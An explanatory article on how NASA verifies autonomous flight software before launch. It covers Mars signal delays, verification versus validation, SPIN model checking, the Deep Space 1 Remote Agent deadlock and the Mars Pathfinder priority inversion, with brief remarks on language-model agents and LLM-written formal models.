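# Verifying autonomous spacecraft software before launch, and whether the approach can work for language-model agents

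## Why must some spacecraft software be trusted before it runs?

Flight software runs on a spacecraft's own computers. It points antennas, fires thrusters, operates instruments and checks for faults. On some missions it also chooses among actions without waiting for a command from Earth, which engineers call onboard autonomy. People on the ground can usually review the results and send corrections, but the corrections may arrive late, and during a few minutes of some missions they cannot arrive at all. Engineers therefore try to establish before launch that the software will work correctly. Language-model agents pose a related problem. In these systems, a language model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through software tools, often faster than a person could review them.

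Spacecraft near Earth need little autonomy. *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* (Brat and Jonsson) describes Earth-observing satellites and lunar missions as easy to control from the ground if there is money for a large operations staff. Ground control is no longer easy farther out. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) gives several technical reasons for moving decisions on board. Signals take too long to arrive. Some situations, such as an impending collision, require faster reactions than a human's, even without a signal delay. Contact is also sometimes lost completely, for instance when a spacecraft passes behind a planet.

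### Signal delay and the seven-minute landing

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres per second. The distance from Earth to Mars varies between 55.7 million and 401.3 million kilometres (Williams, 2007, *Mars Fact Sheet*), so a signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel one way.

| | Distance (million km) | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars at its nearest | 55.7 | 3 min 6 s | 6 min 12 s |
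| Landing of the Perseverance rover, February 2021 | about 204 | 11 min 22 s | 22 min 44 s |
| Mars at its farthest | 401.3 | 22 min 19 s | 44 min 37 s |

The delay for Perseverance comes from NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021), and the distance beside it is calculated from that delay. NASA gives a wider range for Mars, four to 24 minutes. Because of the delay, mission controllers have to track two times for each event. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* explains that the European Space Agency's control centre distinguishes the time when something happens at Mars from the time when Earth receives the signal.

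Perseverance took about seven minutes to land on Mars. It entered the atmosphere at nearly 20,000 kilometres per hour and had to come to a stop on the surface, and hundreds of events in between had to happen on time (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*, 2021). By the time staff at the laboratory, which built the rover for NASA, heard that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

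A closer Mars would hardly have helped. Even with the planet at its nearest, if something goes wrong at the moment of entry and a controller replies instantly, the correction arrives after six minutes and 12 seconds, with 48 seconds of the descent left. For any trouble that begins more than 48 seconds after entry, the correction arrives too late. Nobody can steer such a landing from Earth, so everything the spacecraft needs for it must be on board beforehand.

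### Live oversight, delayed oversight and none

Under live oversight, a human watches a system and can stop or correct it before an action takes effect. Crewed spaceflight comes closest to this. Pecheur wrote that each shuttle and space station module in operation had a full team of engineers on Earth constantly monitoring its health.

In delayed oversight, engineers review what a spacecraft has already done by studying its telemetry, the measurements it sends home, and respond with a new plan or a software patch. The Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, worked this way. Controllers sent each rover a plan at the start of every Martian day, or sol, and the rover carried it out alone. A program on the ground called MAPGEN helped prepare those plans. Brat and Jonsson report that mission managers were slow to accept even this ground-based program, mainly because they found it hard to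 be sure it was right.

Perseverance had no oversight of either sort during its descent. This is rare, since most missions to Mars and beyond spend nearly all their time under delayed oversight. Perseverance had delayed oversight during its cruise of almost seven months and has had it on the surface since landing. The descent took seven minutes, about 1/40,000 of the journey.

Delayed oversight is valuable only if the spacecraft survives its mistake and can still receive commands from Earth. Engineers therefore give most spacecraft a safe mode, a simple and stable state in which the machine suspends its activities and waits for instructions. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar response in Robonaut2, a humanoid robot aboard the International Space Station. A fault left the robot unable to distinguish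 the readings of its joint sensors from those of high torque, so its control system froze for safety and waited for Houston. A lander halfway through the atmosphere cannot do this because it has no stable state to fall back on until it reaches the ground.

### What counts as evidence

Space missions are expensive and fail fairly often. Brat and Jonsson cite the two Mars Surveyor spacecraft of 1998, an orbiter and a lander, which together cost more than $300 million. NASA lost both, even though their systems were fairly simple. Managers therefore prefer systems that have already flown, and anyone who proposes new software must provide strong evidence that it is safe.

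That evidence starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions it will face. NASA's software engineering directive (2022), in force until March 2027, distinguishes the two with an old engineering saying: verification shows that "you built it right", and validation that "you built the right thing".

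Software can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification for a rover requires the camera and the computer to be switched on before the rover takes a picture. The software always obeys this rule, so verification succeeds. But the camera also needs ten minutes to warm up, which the specification doesn't mention, and every picture is spoiled. Checking the software against the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the specification itself is incomplete. The distinction between verification and validation is not always this clear. Pecheur notes that it depends on what one counts as the requirements, and prefers to call any mechanised check verification and to reserve the word validation for human review.

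Assurance is the whole body of evidence that justifies trusting a system for a stated use. (NASA's directive applies the word to the activities that produce such evidence.)

### Testing, informal methods and formal methods

In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022) divides the ways of producing this evidence into three types. Chien works at JPL, and the survey covers two decades of autonomous software that flew.

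Testing means running the software, in parts and as a whole, on inputs both inside and outside the range it was designed for. Testers usually place a component in a harness, a program that feeds it a scripted series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. This suits conventional spacecraft, where operators trigger each sequence of actions by command and a tester can do the same. Pecheur explains that it suits autonomous software much less well. Because the software selects its own responses, the tester has more trouble driving it into a chosen situation, and the number of situations multiplies with the size of the system. When several tasks run at once, the same inputs can also lead to different results depending on which task runs first, so a test that passes once may fail when repeated unchanged. An error of this type went undetected through a year of testing and stopped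 an experiment aboard the probe Deep Space 1 in 1999.

Informal methods rely on people reading and thinking. They include design reviews, line-by-line code walkthroughs, safety analyses and coding guidelines. Before an autonomous planner began controlling the Earth Observing One satellite, reviewers studied more than 80 ways in which incorrect operation could harm the spacecraft. These methods can catch bad ideas that nobody would have written a test to find, but they take many hours from people who are hard to replace.

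Formal methods use mathematical analysis or exhaustive search to establish whether software has a particular property. A model checker searches every reachable state of a finite model of the program for a violation of that property. A static analyser examines code, without running it, for errors such as reading past the end of a list or using a variable before it has a value. Some analysers are fast but may miss errors. Others guarantee that they cover all the code, and Brat and Jonsson consider only these much use for certification. A theorem prover helps an expert construct a logical proof that a design has the property, but this takes so much effort and skill that Pecheur thought it suitable only for small designs.

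A proof can establish more than any number of tests, but only about properties that somebody has stated formally. Cardoso and colleagues note that these properties may not capture the real requirements, or that the model may have diverged too far from the program. When an expert translates an algorithm into the checker's language by hand, Chien counts the translation as an informal method, open to human error. So the families of methods overlap, and no mission in the survey relied on only one.

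### From requirements to a decision to fly

Flight software development begins with written requirements. Engineers derive an architecture and a detailed design from them, write the code, and test the smallest units first, then combinations of units, then the whole system. NASA's directive requires projects to maintain links in both directions between these stages, so that engineers can trace a requirement to the test that covers it, or a hazard to the requirement meant to control it.

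Engineers test the software on a series of testbeds, which are hardware or software on the ground that imitates the spacecraft. The first is usually an ordinary workstation. Later ones resemble the real machine more closely, and for a Mars rover the last may be a full-sized rover kept on Earth. According to Chien, AEGIS, a program that lets rovers pick targets for their instruments, went through this whole range before it was used on each of three rover missions. Engineers on the Curiosity rover tested single functions first and built up to mission-like scenarios, including the rover's first Martian day. Because they had limited time, they restricted those scenarios to high- and medium-priority objectives.

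NASA's directive requires projects to validate the software on its target platform or in a high-fidelity simulation, which typically has the same processor, timing, memory size and interfaces as the real system. Such a simulation can still misrepresent the physical world. Control software is built on assumptions about how wheels, motors and soil behave, and if those assumptions are wrong, a testbed built on the same ones won't reveal the error. Brat and Jonsson say that a better testbed only moves the problem to validating the testbed. They consider field tests unavoidable, though even those only approximate Mars. NASA (2021), in an article on autonomous guidance, said that design takes only about 20% of the time on a typical spacecraft project, and that the verification and validation needed for flight certification take the other 80%.

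NASA's directive sets its strictest requirements for software whose failure could injure people, cause major damage or end the mission. Tests of this safety-critical code must achieve full "modified condition/decision coverage", which means showing that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For a valve that opens only if the pressure is high and a switch is armed, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure condition false, and one with only the switch condition false. The valve should open in the first test and stay shut in the other two. Such tests are good at exposing faulty logic but reveal little about what happens when events arrive in an unexpected order.

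Safety-critical and mission-critical software must also start up in a known safe state and be able to return the system to one. It must reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order, and no single software event may trigger an identified hazard. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software.

The directive allows a project to ask to be excused from a requirement and specifies who must agree. The project manager defines the acceptance criteria and records the risk and the reasons for any departure. Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering and in safety, approve or refuse the request. The responsible program, project or operations manager must then formally accept the risk. If human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their representatives, must also accept it. JPL is a contractor, so the rules bind it only as far as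 its contract with NASA provides.

The most important projects also need independent verification and validation, in which an organisation separate from the developers in its technical work, management and funding does its own checks. NASA requires this for all projects in its top category, for those in the next category whose payloads fall into its two most demanding risk classes, and for any others the head of a mission directorate selects. Only the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can grant an exception. Projects must give the independent team access to their source code and data and respond to every issue it raises, though the directive does not say they must agree.

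NASA's centre for this work is the Katherine Johnson facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, which is independent of the developers. The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025) reported a White House proposal to reduce the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million. Congress largely ignored the cuts proposed for NASA as a whole that year, according to NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*. A May 2026 memo, reproduced in NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026), announced a move to bring core positions at the facility into the civil service.

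### What "certified" means

Before delivery, a project must verify that all the software's requirements "have been met or dispositioned", and that developers have resolved the defects "designated for resolution prior to delivery". To disposition a requirement is to decide what to do about it, which may include accepting that the software does not meet it. Known defects that were not designated for resolution may remain. Certifying software therefore means accepting it for a stated use after reviewing the evidence and the remaining risk, and does not prove that it is free of errors.

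Experience would not support such a claim either. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the space shuttle's flight software, which engineers had checked with exceptional care, and 1.4 per thousand in a broader survey of software. The onboard planner for Perseverance has about 56,000 lines, so it would contain five or six undiscovered defects at the shuttle's rate and nearly 80 at the broader rate. Most defects do little harm, and NASA has projects grade them by severity, from loss of life or vehicle down to faults that operators can work around. But projects can grade only the defects that have been found. Even if software was accepted for an earlier mission, the directive requires a new project that reuses it to verify and validate it again for its new use.

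## How does model checking work, and why did a bug it could find still reach Deep Space 1?

The error that stopped the experiment aboard Deep Space 1 was a race condition, which appears only when tasks take their turns in a particular order. A tester usually can't choose that order, but a model checker tries every order its model allows. In 1997, two years before the failure, NASA researchers used a model checker to find a nearly identical error in a different part of the same software.

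### Two tasks and one number

In *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur illustrates the problem with two tasks that share a stored number, which starts at 0. Each task reads the number, adds one and writes the result back. If one task finishes before the other starts, the final number is 2, as it should be. But if both tasks read the number before either writes to it, each reads 0 and writes 1, and the final number is 1.

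With the tasks labelled A and B, their four steps can happen in six orders:

| Order of steps | Final number |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

In a real test, though, the four bad orders out of six may come up very rarely, because schedulers usually let a task run for a while before they switch to another. A tester could run this program hundreds of times and see only the correct answer.

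### From a model to an error trace

The NASA researchers used SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs that engineers later applied to parts of the Curiosity rover's software. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) explains how it works. An engineer first writes a model of the program in PROMELA, a small language for describing processes that run at the same time. SPIN turns each process into a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the steps between them. Task A in the example has three states: it has not yet read the number, it has read the number but not written, or it has finished. PROMELA requires every variable to have a limited range and every message queue a limited length, so the number of states is always finite.

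SPIN then combines the automata into one system, whose state records how far each process has got and the value of every variable. From each state, SPIN tries a step by every process that can move. The resulting graph of everything the model can do is called the state space. SPIN follows one path through the graph until it reaches a dead end or a state it has already visited, then backs up to the last untried choice and continues from there. Because it stores visited states, it explores each one only once, even if thousands of different sequences of steps lead to it.

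Some errors show up in a single state. For example, SPIN can detect a deadlock, where unfinished processes are all waiting for each other, without anyone having written a property to look for it. An engineer can also put an assertion into the model, such as "the number is now 2", and SPIN will check it whenever it reaches that point.

Other properties concern whole executions, and engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, the rule that every request eventually gets a response can be broken only by an endless execution in which a response never comes, because in any single state the response might still come later. A system with finitely many states can run forever only by revisiting a state, so the checker has to look for a loop that the system can repeat without ever responding.

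SPIN searches for a violation by translating the opposite of the rule, "at some point there is a request, and no response ever follows", into a Büchi automaton, which recognises endless executions of this type. After a request, the automaton moves into a marked state, where it can stay only as long as no response arrives. SPIN runs the automaton in step with the model. A first search finds every marked state that the combined system can reach, and a second search starts from each of those and tests whether the system can return to it. If it can, SPIN has found a request that goes unanswered forever. If there is no such loop, the rule holds for every execution of the model. Looking for violations also saves work, because there is nothing further to explore if the forbidden behaviour never begins in the model.

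When SPIN finds a violation, it prints an error trace, which lists the steps leading from the start to the error. For the shared number, this might be "A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1". The engineer can replay the trace in a simulator as often as needed, whereas a test that failed once may pass when rerun.

*Using the Validator*, a chapter of Holzmann's 1991 book, compares simulation with exhaustive search on Dekker's algorithm, a classic way to stop two processes from using the same resource at once. Several simulated runs go well, "but that is no proof". The exhaustive search proves that the model of the algorithm contains no error, and it stores only 81 states to do so.

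### How quickly the states multiply

Most real programs have more than 81 states. The number of possible orders for *n* tasks of *k* steps each is (*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ, which grows very fast. Storing states instead of orders greatly reduces how much must be stored. A task with ten steps has 11 positions, counting the start, so *n* such tasks that share no data together have 11ⁿ states.

| Tasks of ten steps each | Possible orders | States |
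|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184,756 | 121 |
| 3 | about 5.6 trillion | 1,331 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10⁹² | about 26 billion |

The last column still grows exponentially, and shared data makes it grow faster. A single 32-bit counter has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each could in principle occur with any combination of positions. Researchers call this growth the state-space explosion. A checker of this type usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time.

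If two steps don't affect each other, their order makes no difference to most properties, so SPIN tries only one of the two orders. In Holzmann's best case, a model in which processes elect a leader, this turned exponential growth into linear growth. Savings in memory and running time are more typically between 10% and 90%, which isn't enough for a model that is thousands of times too big.

The engineer therefore has to leave details out of the model, which is called abstraction. If a property concerns the order of messages, the model can ignore their contents. It might include three tasks where the real program has 30, or a queue that holds two messages where the real one holds 100. Pecheur calls this modelling "the tough job", since the search is automatic.

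These choices determine what a successful search proves. If the model omits the step that causes an error, the search will finish without finding it. A model can also allow behaviour that is impossible in the real program, and then the checker may report an error that doesn't exist. False alarms take time to investigate, but an engineer can recognise one by comparing the trace with the code, whereas an omitted error produces no trace. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, explains that his group at NASA's Ames Research Center mostly chose abstractions that risk false alarms because those abstractions preserve the real errors.

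### The 1997 study of the Remote Agent

Deep Space 1, launched on 24 October 1998, was the first mission in a NASA programme to test new technology in flight. The Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program from Ames and JPL, was one of the 12 technologies on board. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They could instead give the Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and it would work out the commands itself. A planner turned the goals into a plan, an executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once, and a program called Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

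In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, researchers at Ames used SPIN to analyse the core of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how this code handled tasks with conflicting needs, for example when one needed the camera on and another needed it off. Each task had to lock a condition such as "camera on" in a shared table before bringing it about. A database recorded which conditions actually held on the spacecraft. Another task, the daemon, slept until the table or the database changed and then compared the two. If a locked condition no longer held, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

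The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp code to a 500-line PROMELA model. They limited the number of tasks and conditions and dropped nearly everything unrelated to the lock table. Modeling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and checking took about one more week.

They checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends, which they wrote as an assertion at the end of each task. The second was that if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it will eventually stop. In SPIN's notation, where `[]` means "always" and `<>` means "eventually", this was:

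`[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)`

Different versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less. The work revealed five errors. One violated the first property and three the second. The fifth was only an inefficiency that made the program run some code twice.

The error in releasing locks shows how narrow these gaps can be. The programmers had foreseen that the daemon might interrupt a task, and had made sure the task would still release its locks. But they had not protected the release itself, so if the daemon interrupted a task during the release, the task ended with its lock still in place.

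The Remote Agent's programmers said the study found errors they would probably have missed otherwise and exposed a major flaw in the design. All five errors were in the Lisp code as well as the model. The study is weaker evidence that the code had no other errors, because the researchers simplified the code informally and did not prove that the model kept every error. They acknowledge that they may have left some out.

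### A lost wake-up

One of the errors that broke the second property could leave the daemon asleep when it was needed. Each type of event had a counter that went up by one whenever the event occurred. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the current count with one it had noted earlier. If they differed, something had happened while it was busy, so it checked the table again. If they matched, it went to sleep. The trouble lay between the comparison and the sleep, as this sequence with invented counts shows:

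| Step | What happens | Current count | Count the daemon noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon checks the table against the database and finds no conflict. | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | It compares the counts. They match, so it will sleep next. | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Before it can do so, a condition fails on the spacecraft. The event raises the count, but no task is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nobody. | 8 | 7 |
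| 4 | The daemon goes to sleep. | 8 | 7 |

The daemon has missed the signal that should have woken it, and it will stay asleep until something else happens. Programmers call this a lost wake-up. The Ames researchers suggested putting the comparison and the sleep in one critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. The event could then come only before the comparison, when the daemon would detect the new count, or after the daemon was asleep, when the signal would wake it.

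The code that later failed in flight had the same gap, with a worse consequence. Two tasks took turns waking each other, each waiting for an event from the other and then sending one back. If the first task missed its event and went to sleep, it would never send the event that the second was waiting for. Both tasks would then wait forever, because neither could be woken by anything except the other.

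### Preparing to hand over control

The Remote Agent team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day test. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project told the team to keep the camera on because of concerns about temperature, and to limit the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust. The team replaced the six-day test with a two-day version. On 6 May a fault put the spacecraft into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed the time after that to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. That left one week for the Remote Agent, so the project skipped the 12-hour trial and went straight to the two-day test.

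The project could take this risk partly because the Remote Agent was easy to switch off. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a "safety net", a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection that would disable the whole experiment. According to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, all messages between the Remote Agent and the spacecraft passed through a small program in the ordinary flight software. To end the experiment, this program first cut off the messages and then stopped the Remote Agent. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues consider this tight control an important factor in persuading the project to go ahead.

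The safety net did not depend on the Remote Agent working properly, but the Remote Agent could still do damage before anyone switched it off, either by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth or by issuing a harmful command. To test for overuse, the team ran a script that used up those resources. To guard against harmful commands, engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands that the Remote Agent had issued in ordinary test scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. The team also set the Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than the spacecraft's fault protection. If the Remote Agent failed to fix a fault in time, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

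### Hour by hour in May 1999

At 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the test had begun. The spacecraft was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, so a signal took about six minutes and 40 seconds each way.

The first surprise, almost at once, was that the planner was trying and abandoning many more possibilities than it had the day before in a ground test under supposedly identical conditions. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the testbed held different versions of the file that listed the target asteroids, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes, but it is also evidence that a testbed can differ from the spacecraft without anyone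 noticing.

The rest of Monday went well. The team had made the camera's power switch appear stuck, and the Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on. It turned the spacecraft and photographed asteroids while out of contact with Earth, and later started the ion engine.

Around 7:00 on Tuesday morning, some 20 hours into the test, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop. Its executive was no longer carrying out the plan, although the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, so controllers used these to collect information before ending the test, which had met about 70% of its objectives. The run lasted 29 hours, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

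By late Tuesday afternoon the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section, and they soon had a patch. In about ten hours overnight, they designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch. On Wednesday the Deep Space 1 project accepted the scenario but refused to send the patch.

The project decided against using the changed code because one night of testing was not enough to trust it. Experience on the ground also suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. In case it did, the team prepared a procedure for still meeting most of the objectives.

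The team had already grown reluctant to change the code in the months before the flight. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to the Remote Agent's code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug wouldn't come up. Sending the patch on Wednesday would have fixed a rare error that the team understood, at the risk of introducing an unfamiliar one.

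The six-hour scenario ran on Friday morning, 21 May, and met the remaining 30% of the objectives. As the ion engine started up, a message about its state was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, whose record of the engine was wrong from then on, though this did no harm. The team had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and could have had the flight software repeat its messages at intervals, but considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

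Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, gave a different account of the bug more than two decades later on the podcast CoRecursive. He recalled a formal proof that programs in this language could not deadlock if they used only its own constructs. He said a colleague could not get one piece of code to work that way, so the colleague called a lower-level Lisp function, which the proof did not cover. Garret blamed himself for not making the restriction clear.

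This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's memory. Garret also remembered freeing the stuck task by hand and continuing the same run, but the reports from 1999 and 2000 describe a test that ended on Tuesday and a new one on Friday. He said a signal took an hour to make the round trip, while the distance JPL gave at the time implies about 13 minutes. He described his memory of the details as "fairly fuzzy".

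### Why the error escaped

The Remote Agent had been through more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed without a deadlock. JPL counted about 3,000 runs on the ground in all. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the bad timing, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would have been about 5%. Assuming the chance was the same in every run, the tests were good evidence that the error would occur in fewer than one run in a thousand, but it occurred in the first run in space.

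Havelund and colleagues offer a better explanation for this than bad luck. The order in which tasks run is very sensitive to their environment, including the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing. The test environments on the ground all differed somewhat from the spacecraft's, so the bad timing may have been much more likely in flight. If so, more runs on the same testbeds might not have helped much. A timing error also survived the testing of Mars Pathfinder and made its computer reset repeatedly on Mars in 1997.

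The team could run few tests under the most realistic conditions. They ran more than 300 test cases for each of six software releases on their fastest testbeds, which used a simple simulation of the spacecraft. On the two testbeds that most resembled Deep Space 1, they ran ten tests for each of two releases and two tests of the final version. Those testbeds could not run faster than real time and were in heavy demand. On one of them, the team could run only ten tests in four weeks.

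Much of the Remote Agent consisted of general reasoning programs, or engines, which worked from descriptions of the particular spacecraft. The team designed its tests around the descriptions, because those were new, and expected the tests to exercise the engines too. Bernard and colleagues defend this approach for engines that have gone unchanged for years and worked with many descriptions. Newer code had no such record, and the deadlock was in the engine that carried out plans. They recommend using formal methods on the engines in future, since later missions could reuse the engines and share the cost.

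The Ames researchers had found the same bug pattern in 1997, but they did not find it again before launch, for two reasons. Programmers wrote the faulty code after the study had ended, and the study was meant to evaluate model checking and was not part of the process that qualified the Remote Agent for flight. That process relied on conventional testing, and because the Remote Agent was an experiment, NASA didn't hold it to the testing standards for flight software.

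Repeating the study on the new code would also have taken a lot of work. Lowry puts the subsystem that failed at 10,000 lines of Lisp. At the 1997 rate of 12 person-weeks for 3,000 lines, modelling it would have taken about 40 person-weeks, and later changes to the code would have meant revising the model. A rule against going to sleep outside a critical section would have taken much less work, though somebody would have had to turn one bug report into a rule for all later code.

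### The weekend experiment

Soon after the failure, the Ames researchers offered to help. On Friday morning, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without revealing where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The researchers gave themselves until Monday, when the team would return from JPL. They called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the people who had found the bug, though they knew it involved an exchange of signals between the planner and executive processes.

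They split into two groups. On Friday afternoon the first group began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, though it wasn't sure they contained the error. On Saturday afternoon it gave the lines to the second group, explaining how the code worked but not what it suspected. The second group spent most of its time trying to understand the code. By Sunday morning it had built a small model and found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

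Pecheur, who took part, says in his slides that verification had already found the bug two years before. It had found the same pattern, but in different code. The weekend is better evidence of whether verification could have found this bug, but it is limited because people chose the 700 lines before the model checker searched anything. Members of both groups also noticed how closely the code resembled the 1997 error, and Havelund and colleagues say this contributed greatly to narrowing the search. Once they knew where to look, simplifying the code took only about two hours.

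The experiment therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code. The suspicion came from reading the code alone, and the error trace proved that the deadlock could happen. Nobody tried to search the whole subsystem, and the experiment can't show how well a team that didn't remember what happened in 1997 would have done.

### Making the models automatically

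The second group had written its model in Java instead of PROMELA. The 1997 study had spent 12 person-weeks on modelling and one on checking, and the Ames researchers had afterwards built Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into PROMELA so that SPIN could check them. The Remote Agent's code was in Lisp, however, so the group still had to rewrite the relevant part in Java by hand.

They also had to simplify the program. Its event counters could grow without limit, which would have made the state space infinite, so they took an informal shortcut and had the model's counters go 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. If exactly three events arrived between two checks, the count would look unchanged, and the model could go to sleep when the real program would not.

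The researchers later used a tool that made such simplifications automatically. It replaced the counters with facts about them, such as whether the count a task had recorded matched the current one. For each event, the tool worked out which facts would change. If it could not tell whether a fact was still true, the model checker tried both possibilities. The simplified program could therefore do everything the original could, and perhaps more, so no error would disappear. An engineer still had to choose which facts to keep, and a poor choice could make the model too vague to prove anything.

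By 2002 the group had rebuilt Java PathFinder to check Java programs directly. Lowry reports that the amount of code one person could analyse in a day rose from 30 lines in 1997 to 1,000 in 2002. At those rates, a subsystem of 10,000 lines would have taken one person about 330 working days in 1997 and ten in 2002.

Language models can now do some of the modelling. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which an AI coding agent reads source code and writes a model of it in TLA+, a widely used language for describing concurrent systems. Its developers have used it to check 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB. Results depend heavily on the language model and the tools around it. *TLA-Prover* (2026) trains a fairly small language model for this work and reports that, without such training, the checker accepts the specifications from fewer than one in ten attempts.

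A model that leaves out most of the program can also pass the checker easily, so people may still need to make sure that the model matches the code. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, covers seven articles on generating models for model checkers. In at least one, the researchers corrected the generated models by hand before checking them.

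## Why did Mars Pathfinder keep resetting, and what made the repair possible?

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. About a week later, the lander's computer began restarting itself, and each restart ended work for that day. The cause was a timing error that ground tests had not exposed. Pathfinder's engineers found the error, fixed the software and sent the fix to Mars. Deep Space 1 had a similar error two years later, but its team did not send its patch to the spacecraft.

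The most detailed account of the failure is *What really happened on Mars?* (1997) by Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at JPL. Reeves wrote this step-by-step explanation after a less accurate version had spread by email.

### Priorities, locks and a watchdog

The lander had a single processor, so it could run only one task at a time. Programmers gave each task a priority based on how urgent its work was. The operating system, VxWorks from Wind River Systems, always ran the highest-priority task that was ready. If a higher-priority task became ready, VxWorks interrupted the current one and resumed it later.

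Tasks that share data also have to be kept from interfering with each other. A mutual-exclusion lock is a marker that only one task can hold at a time. A task takes the lock before it touches the shared data and releases it afterwards, and any other task that needs the lock has to wait. Locks prevent errors like the one in which two tasks both read 0 and both write 1, but they sometimes make an urgent task wait for an unimportant one.

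A watchdog is a check that triggers an action, usually a restart, when a job has not finished by its deadline. On Pathfinder this check was part of the software for the data bus, the shared line that connected the computer to thrusters, sensors and the weather instrument. The bus ran a fixed cycle eight times a second. In each cycle a distribution task, `bc_dist`, collected the data that had arrived and passed it to the tasks that needed it. A scheduling task, `bc_sched`, then set up the next cycle. If `bc_dist` had not finished when `bc_sched` started, `bc_sched` signalled an error and the computer reset.

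The scheduling task had the highest priority on the lander, apart from one of VxWorks's own tasks. The task that controlled entry and landing came next, followed by the distribution task. The weather task was far below them, along with imaging and other science tasks.

### How the weather task held up the data bus

The sequence below shows how the reset came about. The cycle of 125 milliseconds is Pathfinder's own, and the other times are invented.

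| Time (ms) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A new bus cycle begins. |
| 20 | The weather task takes a lock that it needs for 1 ms. |
| 20.5 | A medium-priority task becomes ready and interrupts the weather task, which still holds the lock. |
| 40 | The bus traffic ends. The distribution task wakes, interrupts the medium-priority task and begins passing on data. |
| 45 | The distribution task tries to send the weather task its data. It needs the lock, so it has to wait. |
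| 45–115 | Medium-priority tasks use the processor. The weather task needs only another 0.5 ms to release the lock, but it never gets a turn. |
| 115 | The scheduling task wakes, finds the distribution task unfinished and declares an error. The computer resets. |

Engineers call this priority inversion, because medium-priority tasks delay a high-priority one. The danger came from the medium-priority tasks, which did not use the lock and could run for any length of time. Waiting half a millisecond for the weather task alone would have done no harm.

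The bad timing was very rare. The computer reset on Monday 14 July for the second time in just over three days, according to *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review. The bus ran eight cycles a second, so it could have completed about two million cycles between the two resets.

### A lock inside the operating system

Most tasks read their bus data from shared memory, but the weather task received its data as messages through a VxWorks facility called a pipe. It waited for these messages by calling a VxWorks function, `select()`. VxWorks kept a list of what each task was waiting for and protected that list with a lock. A task writing to the pipe needed the same lock, while reading from shared memory didn't involve it. When the failure occurred, the weather task was in the middle of releasing the lock.

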